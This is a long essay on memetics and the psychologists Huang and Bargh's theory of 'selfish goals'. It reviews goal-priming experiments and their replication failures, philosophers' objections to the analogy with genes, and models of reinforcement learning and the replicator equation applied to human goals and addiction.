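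| Contagious laughter | the cue to laugh | the laugh |

Versions of an idea that differ in a feature from the middle column can compete for carriers, and one can gain at another's expense. Differences in the last column disappear within a few steps, so they give no version a lasting advantage. Where there are two or more attractors, as with the moon, the difference between the attractors belongs in the middle column, even though learners rebuild everything else.

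Such a benefit does not by itself make a meme selfish, because its copies must also be able to multiply even when this harms its carriers.

### Why memetics declined

Memeticists needed to identify their units and count the copies, but they rarely did either. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, who was sympathetic to memes, called memetics "empirically moribund" apart from some work on birdsong. He blamed definitions so broad that almost anything in culture could be a meme. The *Journal of Memetics* began in 1997 and closed in 2005.

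The word "meme" spread widely. Dawkins searched the web in 1999 and found 5,042 mentions of "memetic", more than of "dumbing down". But he also wrote that he had introduced memes mainly to make a point about genes, which was that natural selection could work on any replicator and DNA was incidental. For that point, another replicator only had to be possible. A science of culture also needs measurements, and it was hard to derive any from Dennett's and Blackmore's large claims about the mind.

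The mathematical study of cultural evolution began at about the same time and assumed less about culture. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a book of models in 1981, and Boyd and Richerson published another in 1985. According to Henrich and Boyd, 19 of the 38 models in the 1985 book deal with traits that vary continuously and allow any amount of error in transmission. Researchers could therefore use those models without first finding a cultural equivalent of the gene.

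They also led to questions that evidence could answer. Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens compared prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada and California. The Nevada arrowheads came in a few uniform types, while the California ones varied widely. Bettinger and Eerkens suggested that hunters in Nevada had copied whole designs from successful hunters, while hunters in California had modified theirs by trial and error. Mesoudi and Michael O'Brien later had people design arrowheads in a laboratory experiment, and found that the two ways of learning could produce the two patterns.

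## The selfish goal theory and the objection that goals leave no copies

Memeticists thought that ideas make copies, but they had trouble counting the copies. Goals are a harder case because nobody expects a wish for a slice of cake to leave any copies. The psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh nevertheless called goals selfish in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries by other researchers and a reply from Huang and Bargh. Several commentators accepted much of the psychology but rejected the comparison with genes.

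### What Huang and Bargh claim

Huang and Bargh define a goal as a mental representation of a desired end-state. For someone about to eat a slice of cake, the end-state is having eaten it. The representation can stay inactive in memory for weeks, then become active when the person gets hungry or walks past a bakery.

An active goal, they argue, affects what a person notices, how the person judges things and what the person does. These effects help to bring about the goal's end-state, whether or not that is good for the person overall. Their theory has four principles:

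- Automaticity: goals can guide behaviour without the person's awareness or control.
- Reconfiguration: the most active goal steers the person's thinking and behaviour towards completing it. A hungry person walking down a street will notice the cafés and may not notice the shoe shops.
- Similarity: conscious and unconscious pursuit have the same structure. If people persist in the face of obstacles when they pursue a goal consciously, they should also do so when they pursue one unconsciously.
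- Inconsistency: different goals are active at different times, so a person's behaviour can look contradictory over a longer period. Someone may join a gym in the morning and buy a cake in the afternoon.

The similarity principle fits Huang and Bargh's account of how goals evolved. They think unconscious pursuit came first and conscious pursuit developed out of it, in which case the two should still work in much the same way.

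Huang and Bargh borrow from Dawkins the relation between a part and the whole that carries it. On the gene's-eye view, an animal's traits exist because they helped genes to spread, and they may be bad for the animal. Huang and Bargh similarly argue that a person's behavior occurs because it serves the most active goal, and that it may be bad for the person. In their theory, completion takes the place of copying, and they write that goals influence people as if "interested only in their own completion".

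Huang and Bargh also describe behaviour as selected at the level of goals, but this is a different sense of "selected". Natural selection favours alleles that leave more copies than their alternatives, usually over many generations. A goal selects a behaviour only in the sense that the person does the one thing, out of all those they could do, that serves the goal. This can happen once, without anything multiplying.

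### Two experiments

Much of the evidence for unconscious goals comes from priming experiments, in which researchers show people a word or picture that brings an idea to mind, then measure its effect on an apparently unrelated task. Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues used this method in *The Automated Will* (2001). Students first looked for words hidden in a grid of letters. Some students' grids included "win", "succeed" and "strive", while the others had neutral words such as "carpet" and "river". All the students then did three more word puzzles. Those who had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average, and the others found 21.5. The students could see the words in the first grid, but their goal of doing well was supposed to be unconscious.

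This result alone does not show that the students had a goal. Reading "succeed" might bring success to mind and briefly make related behaviour more likely, without the student desiring any end-state. Bargh and colleagues therefore looked for the signs of conscious goal pursuit. In another experiment, students made words out of letter tiles, and a voice on an intercom later told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57 per cent of those primed with achievement words carried on, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The similarity principle predicts this kind of persistence. It is also a mild case of a goal overriding something else that the person was supposed to do.

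The health experiments bear more directly on the idea that a goal can harm its carrier. Hill and Durante (2011), in *Courtship, competition, and the pursuit of attractiveness*, tested whether mating goals make young women more willing to risk their health. They showed women photographs of attractive men, to prompt thoughts of courtship, or of attractive women, to prompt thoughts of competition with rivals. In the first experiment, with 257 women, seeing these photographs made women more willing to go tanning and to take dangerous diet pills. A second experiment, with 148 women, gave similar results. Women who saw the photographs also thought themselves less susceptible to the health risks, which seemed to explain part of the effect.

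If the results are sound, they illustrate reconfiguration well, since thinking about mating changed the women's estimate of a danger that had stayed the same. But Hill and Durante measured what women said they were willing to do, not whether they used a sunbed or took a pill. A woman may also reasonably decide that looking attractive is worth some risk, in which case the goal is not working against her interests.

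### How goal priming has fared

Reviews of the published experiments have generally supported priming. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 352 results from 133 studies in which people came across words connected with an action or a goal. On average, the primed groups differed from the comparison groups by about 0.35 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen primed person would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if priming had no effect. *On Priming Action* (2016), a shorter account of the analysis, reports that journals' preference for positive results inflated the average only minimally.

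Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, extended the analysis to 351 studies, including some with primes such as "church" that do not name a behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.37. The effect depended more on goals when the prime named a behaviour, which gives some support to Bargh's interpretation.

Attempts to repeat particular experiments have gone much worse. In 2013 Christine Harris, Hal Pashler and colleagues published two attempts to reproduce the word-puzzle result, with 98 and 66 participants. Neither found an effect, even though the second included a five-minute delay, which Bargh and colleagues had reported made the priming stronger. Both attempts were too small to settle much by themselves, because if the true effect size is 0.35, an experiment of either size would fail to detect it more often than not.

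The wider replication record is harder to dismiss. Researchers have run at least 70 close replications of 49 findings on social priming, the general term for the influence of incidental cues on thought and behaviour. An author of the original study took part in 18 of them, and 12 of those found a significant effect in the expected direction. None of the 52 replications by independent teams found such an effect, and their average effect was practically zero (0.002 standard deviations).

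Many of these replications were not about goals, and some kinds of priming may be real while others are not. Even so, the replications deserve more weight than the averages of about 0.35. A review can combine only the results that researchers report, and its statistical corrections may fail if researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one. Someone who repeats a published experiment has less freedom to do this, because they are following the earlier study's method.

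Small samples cause a related problem in studies of goal priming at work. In 2021 Xiao Chen, Gary Latham and colleagues combined 23 studies and found an average effect of 0.45. The effect was larger in real workplaces, at 0.68, than in laboratories, at 0.42. But the eight workplace results came from only 357 people, about 45 per result. With 45 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results, the published average would be above 0.6 even if the true effect were much smaller.

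In *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (2015), David Shanks, Miguel Vadillo and colleagues tested claims that mating primes make men spend more conspicuously and take more risks. None of their eight studies, which had more than 1,600 participants in total, reproduced the effects. These results do not directly contradict Hill and Durante, who studied women and health risks, but the method of priming was similar.

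The failed replications weaken the automaticity principle most, at least where it implies that a passing word or picture can set off a goal. The reconfiguration and inconsistency principles depend much less on priming, because we know without word-puzzle experiments that hungry people think about food and that people break their own resolutions. The objections to calling goals selfish would apply even if every experiment had replicated.

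### What a goal gains by completion

The philosopher David Spurrett made the main objection in *Cui bono?* (2014), whose Latin title means "to whose benefit?" Genes and memes benefit by gaining copies, and evolutionary game theory measures that benefit by counting descendants. But Huang and Bargh hardly mention replication except when they summarise Dawkins, and they avoid the word "meme". Spurrett asked how goals could benefit if they do not replicate.

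He thought there was no good answer. A goal that is separate from the person and makes no copies of itself gains nothing, because only the person can enjoy the cake. If the goal does share in the person's enjoyment, it is just one of the person's preferences and is not selfish.

Huang and Bargh could reply that completion is a goal's success, just as copying is a gene's. A gene does not enjoy its copies, and on Godfrey-Smith's view it gains nothing beyond them, so it may seem unfair to require that a goal gain something beyond its completion.

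The reply leaves out what copying explains. The alleles in today's mice are those that left copies in the past, which explains why many of them have effects that promote copying. The *t* haplotype makes a poison and an antidote because earlier versions that did so outnumbered versions that did not. Completing a goal does not by itself leave copies of the goal. If active goals have effects that promote their completion, something else must explain this, perhaps the evolution of brains or what the person has learned. A thermostat also brings about a particular end-state. It will keep heating a house whose owner cannot pay the bill, but people explain this by how the manufacturer built it, not by any interest of the thermostat's.

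Spurrett also asked how a selfish goal could get a person to do anything. People have one pair of hands and limited time, and they have to weigh food, money, effort, pain and delay against one another. However the brain compares these, it ends by sending one set of commands to the muscles. A goal that offered nothing the person responded to would always lose to the alternatives. Spurrett concluded that goals must "pay their way" in some kind of incentive, such as a common currency of reward.

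Goals differ from selfish genes in that they can affect the world only through what a person is motivated to do. The *t* haplotype disables rival sperm without the mouse wanting anything, and a transposable element can copy itself within a genome while its carrier is asleep. The more a theory explains a person's behaviour by ordinary motivation, the less is left for a separate interest of the goal to explain.

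### Whether it matters that goals come to an end

The neuroscientist Björn Merker objected that goals, unlike genes, do not outlast their carriers. Outlasting its carrier is part of what lets a gene gain at the carrier's expense. A mouse that carries *t* can die young and *t* will continue in its pups, but a craving that leads to a fatal accident ends with the person who had it.

A goal that dies with its carrier could still be a replicator, however. Selection works on the antibody genes in B cells during an infection, although nearly all of them disappear when the animal dies. Merker's objection therefore shows only that goals are not germ-line replicators. To show that they are not dead-end replicators either, one has to add that they do not multiply while the person is alive.

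Gordon Moskowitz and Emily Balcetis pointed out that most goals end much sooner than that. In *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals* (2014), they argued that unconscious goals are selfless, because pursuing them brings them to an end. Someone who wants a slice of cake usually stops wanting it after eating one.

The priming experiments offer some evidence for this. Weingarten and colleagues found that priming effects appeared to shrink when people had already had a chance to satisfy the goal. If priming only brought a word to mind, we would have less reason to expect satisfaction to matter. The finding therefore supports the view that at least some primes activate goals, and it suggests that these goals fade once people satisfy them. However, it has the same weaknesses as the experiments it came from.

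Dawkins's definition of selfishness measures welfare by chances of survival, so an active goal would be selfish if it tended to keep itself active. A craving that made a person linger at the bakery window every day and never buy anything would do this much better than one that led straight to the counter. Many goals stop being active once they are completed, so Dawkins would have had to call them self-sacrificing if they were, as Huang and Bargh put it, "interested only in their own completion."

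Completing a goal ends only its activity. A person who has eaten a cake still knows what it is to have eaten one, and will want to again. But this does not show that the goal benefits from being completed. The representation was already in memory before the person ate the cake, so completing the goal neither saved nor multiplied it.

Moskowitz and Balcetis made two further arguments about whose interests goals serve. They held that unconscious goals grow out of conscious choices connected with well-being, and that these goals direct attention in ways that promote it. For example, in a 2011 article with Peizhong Li, Moskowitz reported that people with the goal of treating others equally inhibited stereotypes. Someone who has deliberately adopted such a goal may well be glad if it operates without further thought. Weingarten and colleagues also found stronger priming for behaviours and goals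 that people valued more, as one would expect if a goal's strength came from the person's own values.

These arguments suggest that goals usually serve people, but Huang and Bargh claim only that they do not always do so. A goal adopted for good reasons can persist after those reasons no longer apply. A student who learned to finish every assignment no matter what may still do so as an adult, long after it has stopped being worth the lost sleep.

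### Whether anything is good for a goal

In *Goals are not selfish* (2014), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Frank von Hippel rejected the metaphor altogether. They argued that an organism can be a vessel that furthers the interests of its genes, but not those of its goals. More food, safety or copies can make an animal or a lineage of genes better off, but nothing comparable would make a goal better off, since being completed is not a benefit that the goal goes on to have.

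They also argued that the metaphor is unnecessary, because evolutionary theory already predicts that goals will conflict with one another and with a long life. The biologist Peter Medawar, whom they cite, explained in 1952 that selection has less effect late in life because many animals have already died from other causes by then. Suppose an allele adds 0.1 offspring early in life but causes a disease that prevents 0.5 offspring later. If only one carrier in ten lives long enough to get the disease, the average loss is 0.05, which is less than the gain, so the allele will spread.

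The women in Hill and Durante's experiments faced a similar trade-off between a possible gain in attractiveness now and a possible loss of health years later. The von Hippels also cite an experiment by Richard Ronay and William von Hippel, in which young men took more physical risks in the presence of an attractive woman. If selection has shaped people to accept such risks when they have a chance to attract a mate, we can explain both results without attributing interests to the goal.

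The von Hippels went too far in saying that the metaphor provides "no purchase" on these trade-offs, if they meant that a theory of goals has nothing to add. Evolutionary theory can explain why people accept some risks for the sake of mating, but it doesn't explain by itself how the same woman can judge a sunbed dangerous on one occasion and less so on another. Huang and Bargh's subtitle calls goals the "proximate cause" of behaviour, which is biologists' term for the mechanism that produces a behaviour at the time, as opposed to the history of selection that produced the mechanism. A theory of goals can be useful at that level, but it needs only a claim about how active goals affect judgement, not a claim that goals are selfish.

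### A driving gene, a chain letter and a slice of cake

Applying the four requirements to a single goal makes it easier to see what the objections have in common. The table compares the goal of eating a slice of chocolate cake with two selfish replicators, the *t* haplotype in mice and a chain letter that threatens its readers with death.

| Requirement | *t* haplotype | Chain letter with a threat | Goal of eating the cake |
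|---|---|---|---|
| Copies form lineages | Pups inherit *t* and can pass it on | People copy the letters they receive | Eating the cake makes no second goal |
| Copies inherit differences | Mutations in *t* pass to later copies | New endings and typing errors pass to later letters | There is no copy to inherit a taste for chocolate |
| Differences affect the number of copies | A male passes *t* to at least 90 per cent of his young, instead of half | The threat makes more readers comply | A stronger craving is more likely to succeed, but leaves no more copies |
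| Copies can part from the carrier's welfare | *t* can spread while carriers lose young | The letter spreads while it frightens its readers | Completion can part from the person's welfare, but there are no copies |

The goal comes closest to meeting the last requirement. If the person has diabetes, eating the cake may complete the goal and make the person ill. Huang and Bargh noticed this feature, which makes the comparison with genes attractive. But the goal fails the other three requirements, which allow a gene or a meme to benefit.

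Suppose 100 people have a strong craving for cake and give in to it on nine days out of ten, while another 100 have a mild craving and give in on three days out of ten. After one day, the strong craving has been completed 90 times and the mild one 30 times, so the strong craving is three times as successful by Huang and Bargh's measure. But the next day there are still 100 people with each craving, so the strong craving's share has not changed. If each completion were a copy and the copies replaced the originals, the strong craving would make up 75 per cent of all the cravings on the second day and 90 per cent on the third.

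Huang and Bargh answered that people pursue successful goals more often, which would give goals something like a difference in numbers. That difference depends on what happens over many occasions, and completing a goal once does not guarantee that people will pursue it more often. A single completed goal, however strong, has no growth rate to put into the replicator equation.

### The genes behind the goals

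The psychologists Steven Neuberg and Mark Schaller were more sympathetic. In *The Selfish Goal Meets the Selfish Gene*, they called the analogy "both clever and useful" and particularly valued the reconfiguration principle. But they thought Huang and Bargh had missed a more direct connection between goals and genes. Many goals come from motivational systems that evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, such as those for finding food, avoiding disease, attracting mates and raising children. In their view, these goals are among the effects that genes have on the body, as a bird's wing is, rather than merely being similar to selfish genes.

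This also gives a reason for reconfiguration. A response that helps with one problem may interfere with the response to another. An animal that has seen a predator, for example, will do better if it stops looking for food for a while. Selection can therefore favour brains in which the active goal suppresses attention to other things.

Neuberg and Schaller argued that this approach yields predictions that would be hard to make without it. Infectious disease has always been a danger, and many customs, such as those about preparing food, once helped to prevent it. People who are worried about disease might therefore become more attached to custom in general. Several studies found that such people liked conformists more, judged breaches of social norms more harshly and held more conservative attitudes. Other studies found that a frightening film or a dark room made people who were not Black more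 likely to see danger or anger in Black men. Neuberg and Schaller attributed this to a self-protection system that responds to signs that a stranger belongs to another group.

Most of these findings came from experiments that briefly activated a goal, so the problems with priming may affect them too. The explanation for the results about race is also open to question. People learn racial stereotypes from their society, and fear could bring those stereotypes to mind even if people had no evolved system for detecting outsiders.

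If Neuberg and Schaller are right about the origin of goals, goals are more closely linked to genes, and the case for selfish goals is weaker. A craving for sugar probably spread because it led our ancestors to eat ripe fruit, which was good for them and for the alleles behind the craving. The craving now leads people to eat too much cake, because food has changed faster than genes. The allele was always the beneficiary. Like a wing, the craving is part of how an allele affected its carriers, and we can explain it without giving it an interest of its own.

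Neuberg and Schaller also accepted that many goals, such as writing their commentary, have no obvious connection with reproduction. For those goals, the link through genes is distant at best, and any claim that they are selfish has to rest on the analogy alone.

### What an imperfect analogy can do

Huang and Bargh replied to their critics that an analogy can guide research without being perfect. There are good precedents, such as Darwin's use of pigeon breeding to explain natural selection. Breeders have intentions, unlike nature, but his argument needed only some variants to leave more offspring than others, which is true in both cases.

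Midgley's rule about pruned metaphors allows Huang and Bargh to drop copying from the comparison if none of their conclusions depends on it. They can still conclude that an active goal biases people's judgement, but not that goals which harm people will become common as long as they are good at getting people to pursue them. Driving genes and chain letters can become common despite the harm they do only because their success consists of making more copies.

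I also doubt that the analogy has guided much research. Bargh had been writing about unconscious motives since 1990, and the experiments on achievement words and tanning both appeared before the 2014 article, although Bargh and Huang had published an earlier version of the theory in 2009. Hill and Durante based their hypothesis on ideas about mating and competition, and did not need selfish goals to arrive at it. So far the analogy has mainly organised results that psychologists had reached in other ways. This is a legitimate use, but a weaker one than predicting something new.

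The philosopher Bence Nanay thought the analogy was harmful. In *Unconscious Goals*, he distinguished two possible meanings of Huang and Bargh's definition. A hungry person can have the specific goal of eating the piece of chocolate cake on the table, or the unspecific goal of eating something. A specific goal is self-contained and can motivate an action alone, so it looks rather like a gene. An unspecific goal can motivate an action only if the person also has a separate representation of something edible.

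Nanay argued that most of Huang and Bargh's examples involve unspecific goals, and that explaining them requires the two separate parts. Sometimes the goal comes first, as when a hungry person looks in the fridge. At other times, a person who was not thinking about food sees a cake in a café window and then wants to eat. Researchers who imagine goals as self-contained agents may overlook this difference, since the goal alone appears to drive the behavior in both cases.

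Nanay's criticism is a good reason for caution, but psychologists can accept the distinction and keep the rest of the theory. Readers can also keep the comparison with genes while remembering that genes are less self-contained than they look. A driver works only if other parts of the cell copy it, and its success depends on its rival.

The word "selfish" can similarly mislead readers about what happens when two goals are active together. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2014) offered what he called a friendly extension of the theory in *Unconsciously competing goals can collaborate or compromise*. He pointed out that neither goal has to win complete control. A person who wants both to eat cake and to lose weight may order a slice and eat half, or share it with a friend. Huang and Bargh can accommodate such compromises, since selfish parties can bargain, but their emphasis on the most active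 goal makes the possibility easy to forget.

### Whether "selfish" adds anything to "conflicting"

To explain much of the behaviour that interests Huang and Bargh, we need only assume that people want more than one thing. Spurrett observed that people can't rest and work at the same time, and this explains why a tired person with a deadline feels torn without any appeal to selfish goals. We don't need selfish goals to explain why preferences reverse over time either, because people generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the evidence suggests that its value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

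A simple formula with this property divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2*d*, where *d* is the delay in days and 0.2 is an illustrative figure. Suppose someone going to a party in ten days can either eat cake there, worth 10 at the time, or refuse it and enjoy being slimmer five days later, worth 15 at that time.

| | Value of the cake | Value of being slimmer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the party | 10/3 = 3.3 | 15/4 = 3.75 | refuse the cake |
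| At the party | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | eat the cake |

The person resolves to refuse the cake and then eats it, although the two rewards and the way of valuing them haven't changed. The preference would never reverse if value fell by the same percentage every day. The reversal is the kind of contradiction that the inconsistency principle describes, and this explanation of it doesn't require a goal to act for itself.

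Reconfiguration is a better candidate for what "selfish" adds. Suppose a woman values a tan at 5. She thinks tanning has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm that she counts as a loss of 40, so the expected loss is 8 and she stays out of the sun. A goal connected with mating could change her decision in two ways. If it raised the value of the tan to 10, she would knowingly accept the risk, and this would be an ordinary conflict in which one desire outweighed another. It could instead leave the value of the tan at 5 and lower her estimate of the danger to 10 per cent. The expected loss would then be 4, and she would go tanning because she had underestimated the danger.

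"Conflicting" covers the first possibility but not the second, in which one goal wins partly by distorting the information that should have counted against it. Hill and Durante's second experiment is evidence for this kind of distortion, because the primed women thought they were less susceptible to harm. Even apart from doubts about the priming, this evidence is not conclusive, because a woman may decide to go tanning first and then play down the danger to justify herself. When a survey asks both questions in one session, it is hard to tell whether the decision or the lower estimate of danger came first. In a stronger test, researchers would ask women to estimate the danger before they knew they would have a choice to make, and pay them for accurate answers.

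So Huang and Bargh's theory makes a testable claim that goes beyond conflict between goals. "Biased" would express that claim as well as "selfish" does, without suggesting that the goal benefits. "Selfish" is worth keeping for the *t* haplotype because the haplotype's success in leaving copies explains its poison. To explain a goal in the same way, psychologists would have to show that its past successes made it more common or more powerful, and they cannot show that from a single completed goal.

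## Whether repetition, teaching or persistence can replace copying

Completing a goal once leaves no copies of it, but people pursue many goals repeatedly. In their reply to the commentaries, Huang and Bargh argued that people are more likely to pursue a goal again if they have succeeded at it before, which they described as a replication of the goal into the future. Someone who enjoys a first race enters another, and after a few years may be racing every month. On this view, the copies are the later occasions when the same person pursues the same goal.

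This is a better answer to Spurrett than completion alone, because the number of occasions can rise and fall, and one goal can gain occasions that another loses. It also connects selfish goals with the older idea that learning is a kind of selection.

### Learning as selection

In reinforcement, rewarded behaviour becomes more likely to recur. A hungry rat that happens to press a lever and receives food will press it more often. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection, individual learning and the evolution of cultures all involve the same kind of cause. The rat presses the lever because food followed earlier presses, not because of the food it is about to receive. Similarly, a bird has wings because of what wings did for its ancestors. Skinner thought this kind of cause existed only in living things and the machines they make.

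Twenty years later David Hull, who had drawn the distinction between replicators and interactors, tried to make the comparison exact. In *A general account of selection* (2001), he, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn looked for one definition of selection to cover genes, the immune system and operant learning (learning from the consequences of one's actions). They admitted that it was hard to include all three without making the definition empty. They defined selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others. In operant learning, for example, a rat's lever presses vary in force and timing, some of them deliver food, and the rat then makes more presses like those.

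A sympathetic comment, *Operant Learning and Selectionism*, says the main difference is that organisms replicate across space while responses replicate across time. A mouse and its pups exist side by side, but responses occur one after another.

Others denied that responses replicate. Grantham (2001), in *Do operant behaviors replicate?*, pointed out that Hull's own account of selection requires things that form lineages by reproducing, and lever presses do not reproduce. Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, agreed, and thought reinforcement resembled directed mutation more than natural selection, because in directed mutation the environment would change an organism in a useful direction instead of letting better variants multiply. Hull and Glenn (2005), in *Multiply concurrent replication*, conceded that operant learning poses more serious problems for their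 account than genes or the immune system do.

Under Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate, a later action is a copy of an earlier one only if the earlier one is responsible for the likeness. In an experiment from 1948, Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Most of the birds developed a ritual, such as turning in circles or poking their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner thought each bird was repeating whatever it had happened to be doing when the food arrived. If so, later actions inherited an accidental feature of an earlier one. But in 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag watched pigeons more closely and found that nearly all of them ended up pecking when food was due. Pigeons are inclined to peck when they expect food, so the birds had apparently supplied the movement themselves, like people who redraw a star.

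Some behaviour passes on accidental differences. A violinist who stumbles on an easier fingering for a passage will probably use it next time, because the performance changes her memory and her memory shapes the next performance. This path is no less direct than that of a birdsong, which goes from sound to brain and back to sound. But the violinist has only one memory of the passage, which she revises, so the line of inheritance does not branch as it can when a mouse's gene enters several pups and mutates differently in each. Grantham is therefore right that operant behaviour lacks lineages of the kind genes form, although it can have a limited form of inheritance.

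Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain general Evolutionary Process*, defend learning as an evolutionary process in its own right. They argue that the word "learning" explains very little by itself, much as "evolution" explained little before Darwin identified how it worked. This is a good reason to look for the mechanism of learning, which may resemble natural selection mathematically even if actions are not replicators.

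### From a learning rule to the replicator equation

In 1973 the economist John Cross studied a simple rule of reinforcement, based on work by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s. Applied to goals, it works as follows:

1. A person pursues goal i with probability pᵢ, and doing so brings a reward uᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. After pursuing goal i, the person becomes more likely to choose it again. Its probability rises by uᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is a fraction uᵢ of the distance to certainty. The probability of every other goal falls by the same fraction uᵢ of its current value.
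3. Goal i therefore gains uᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when the person pursues it, which happens with probability pᵢ. It loses uⱼpᵢ when the person pursues another goal j, which happens with probability pⱼ.
4. Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives an expected change of pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σpⱼuⱼ is the average reward.

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares and rewards in place of payoffs.

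Suppose someone spends each evening either running, which brings a reward of 0.8, or watching television, which brings 0.4, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The average reward is 0.6, so the formula predicts that the probability of running will rise on average by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1 after one evening. If the person runs, the probability rises by 0.8 × 0.5, to 0.9. If the person watches television, it falls by 0.4 × 0.5, to 0.3. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average new probability is 0.6, which is the predicted rise of 0.1.

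No individual follows the average, however. After one evening the probability is either 0.9 or 0.3, so chance can determine the habit early. With steps this large, nearly a quarter of people who start at 0.5 will end up watching television almost every evening, although running always brings them more reward. A useful allele can similarly be lost by chance while it is still rare.

Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that this element of chance disappears in the limit. As people choose more often and each choice changes the probabilities less, the learning process converges to the replicator equation. If each step is a tenth as large, for example, the probability of running climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 55 evenings, and very few people settle on television. In the working-paper version, they give the conditions for this result and find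 that the replicator equation is still important when those conditions are not met.

Huang and Bargh can assign a growth rate to a goal if they count repeated pursuits and specify how reward affects them.

### How much the equation shows

Goals can follow the replicator equation, as genes do, without being replicators. Suppose a woman puts £1,000 in each of two savings accounts, one paying 8 per cent annual interest and the other 4 per cent. After a year, the first contains £1,080 out of £2,120, or 50.9 per cent of her money. If interest were compounded continuously, that account's share would follow the replicator equation exactly, but no pound makes copies that inherit its features. Any quantities that grow at different proportional rates behave this way, so fitting the equation does not show whether there are lineages or inheritance.

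The match also depends on the learning rule. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe Q-learning, a more far-sighted rule. A learner who uses it keeps a score for each action in each situation, and after every choice moves the score towards

reward now + γ × (best score available in the next situation)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose eating cake brings 0.8 now but leads to a situation worth only 0.2, while refusing it brings 0.4 and leads to one worth 1. If γ is 0, cake wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If γ is 0.9, refusing wins by 1.3 to 0.98, and the two are equal when γ is 0.5. The goal of eating cake therefore gains or loses ground according to how far ahead its carrier looks, even though the cake and the craving are the same.

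The difference is larger when two people learn from each other. In one prisoner's dilemma that Zheng and colleagues discuss, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 0.2 and the other gets 1.2. A player always scores 0.2 more by defecting, so defection takes over under the replicator equation. But in simulations, two Q-learners that gave weight to past experience and future reward mostly learned to cooperate. When they gave little weight to future reward or quickly forgot what they had learned, defection usually prevailed.

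### Reward instead of completion

Even under Cross's rule, reward makes a goal more frequent, and reward is different from completion. In the earlier example, people satisfy the strong craving on nine days out of ten and the mild one on three. If satisfying the strong craving brings a reward of 0.2 and satisfying the mild one brings 0.9, the average rewards are 0.18 and 0.27. A person who had both cravings and began by pursuing them equally often would come to pursue the mild one more, although the strong one is three times as likely to reach its end-state.

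Many people work for years towards a promotion and then find the new job dull. They have completed the goal, but they may well not try for another promotion. Conversely, an occasional win can keep gamblers trying to win back their losses, a goal they almost never complete. Huang and Bargh's reply can explain which goals become frequent only by giving up the claim that goals are "interested only in their own completion".

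In *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2014) accepted that a person's choices come from competing processes, with no inner self in charge of them. He calls these processes interests, and defines an interest as the set of behaviours and thoughts based on a particular source of reward. But he objected that Huang and Bargh never specify what decides the competition. They say that features of a situation activate goals, but don't explain why one feature prevails when two conflict.

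Ainslie also thought selfish goals could not explain why people remain in conflict with themselves. If one goal were stronger, it should win every time and the conflict should end. He attributed the lasting conflict to the way value falls with delay, which can lead a dieter to repeatedly resolve to refuse cake at a party and then eat it.

His theory adds that interests can bargain. With the values used earlier, eating cake at tonight's party is worth 10 and refusing it is worth 7.5, because the reward of being slimmer is five days away. Suppose the dieter treats this choice as a test case for seven more parties at ten-day intervals. Seen from tonight, eating cake at all eight parties is worth about 20.2 in total and refusing it at all eight is worth about 20.4, so the dieter refuses, although the cake is just as close as before.

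The bargain depends on believing that tonight's choice predicts later ones. A dieter who decides that a friend's birthday doesn't count is back to comparing 10 with 7.5. Ainslie describes the bargain as a form of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a person's interests at different times cooperate as long as none appears to have defected. Excuses help to preserve this cooperation, because an exception for a birthday looks less like a broken resolution.

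Here the word "interest" is useful because it identifies the sides in a conflict and what each is competing for. But the reward that settles the conflict comes from the person's brain, and one can describe the bargain as a person weighing near rewards against distant ones.

### Whose payoff the reward is

In evolutionary game theory, a payoff in offspring also means more copies of the strategy. Reward has no such fixed link to anyone's success. Ainslie calls it a proxy for evolutionary adaptiveness. Eating, mating and other things that reward a person are usually also good for the person's genes, and often for the person.

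Addictive drugs break this connection because they produce reward without the food or the mate. Suppose a cigarette brings an immediate reward of 0.8 and later harm equivalent to a loss of 0.6, while a walk brings 0.4 and does no harm. Someone who chooses each half the time has an average net benefit of 0.3. Cross's rule depends only on immediate reward, so after one choice the probability of smoking rises to 0.6 on average. The average net benefit falls to 0.28, and it will reach 0.2 if the person ends up always smoking. The goal of smoking becomes more frequent, displacing its rival and leaving its carrier worse off, much as the *t* haplotype does in mice.

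Smoking sometimes benefits the smoker by giving pleasure, even though it also does harm. But a reward can reinforce behaviour without being pleasant. In 1991, R. J. Lamb and colleagues let volunteers with a history of opioid addiction press a lever to earn injections. The volunteers worked for a low dose of morphine that they could not tell from a placebo by how it felt, but they did not keep working for the placebo. In this case, "reward" can only mean whatever makes the behaviour more likely to recur.

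If that is all it means, the goal's benefit is just that the person pursues it more often, as a gene's benefit is that it has more copies. Addiction therefore gives Huang and Bargh most of what they need, but it doesn't supply separate copies. When a smoker quits for good, no other copies of that smoker's goal remain, whereas *t* survives the death of any one mouse because other mice carry copies of it.

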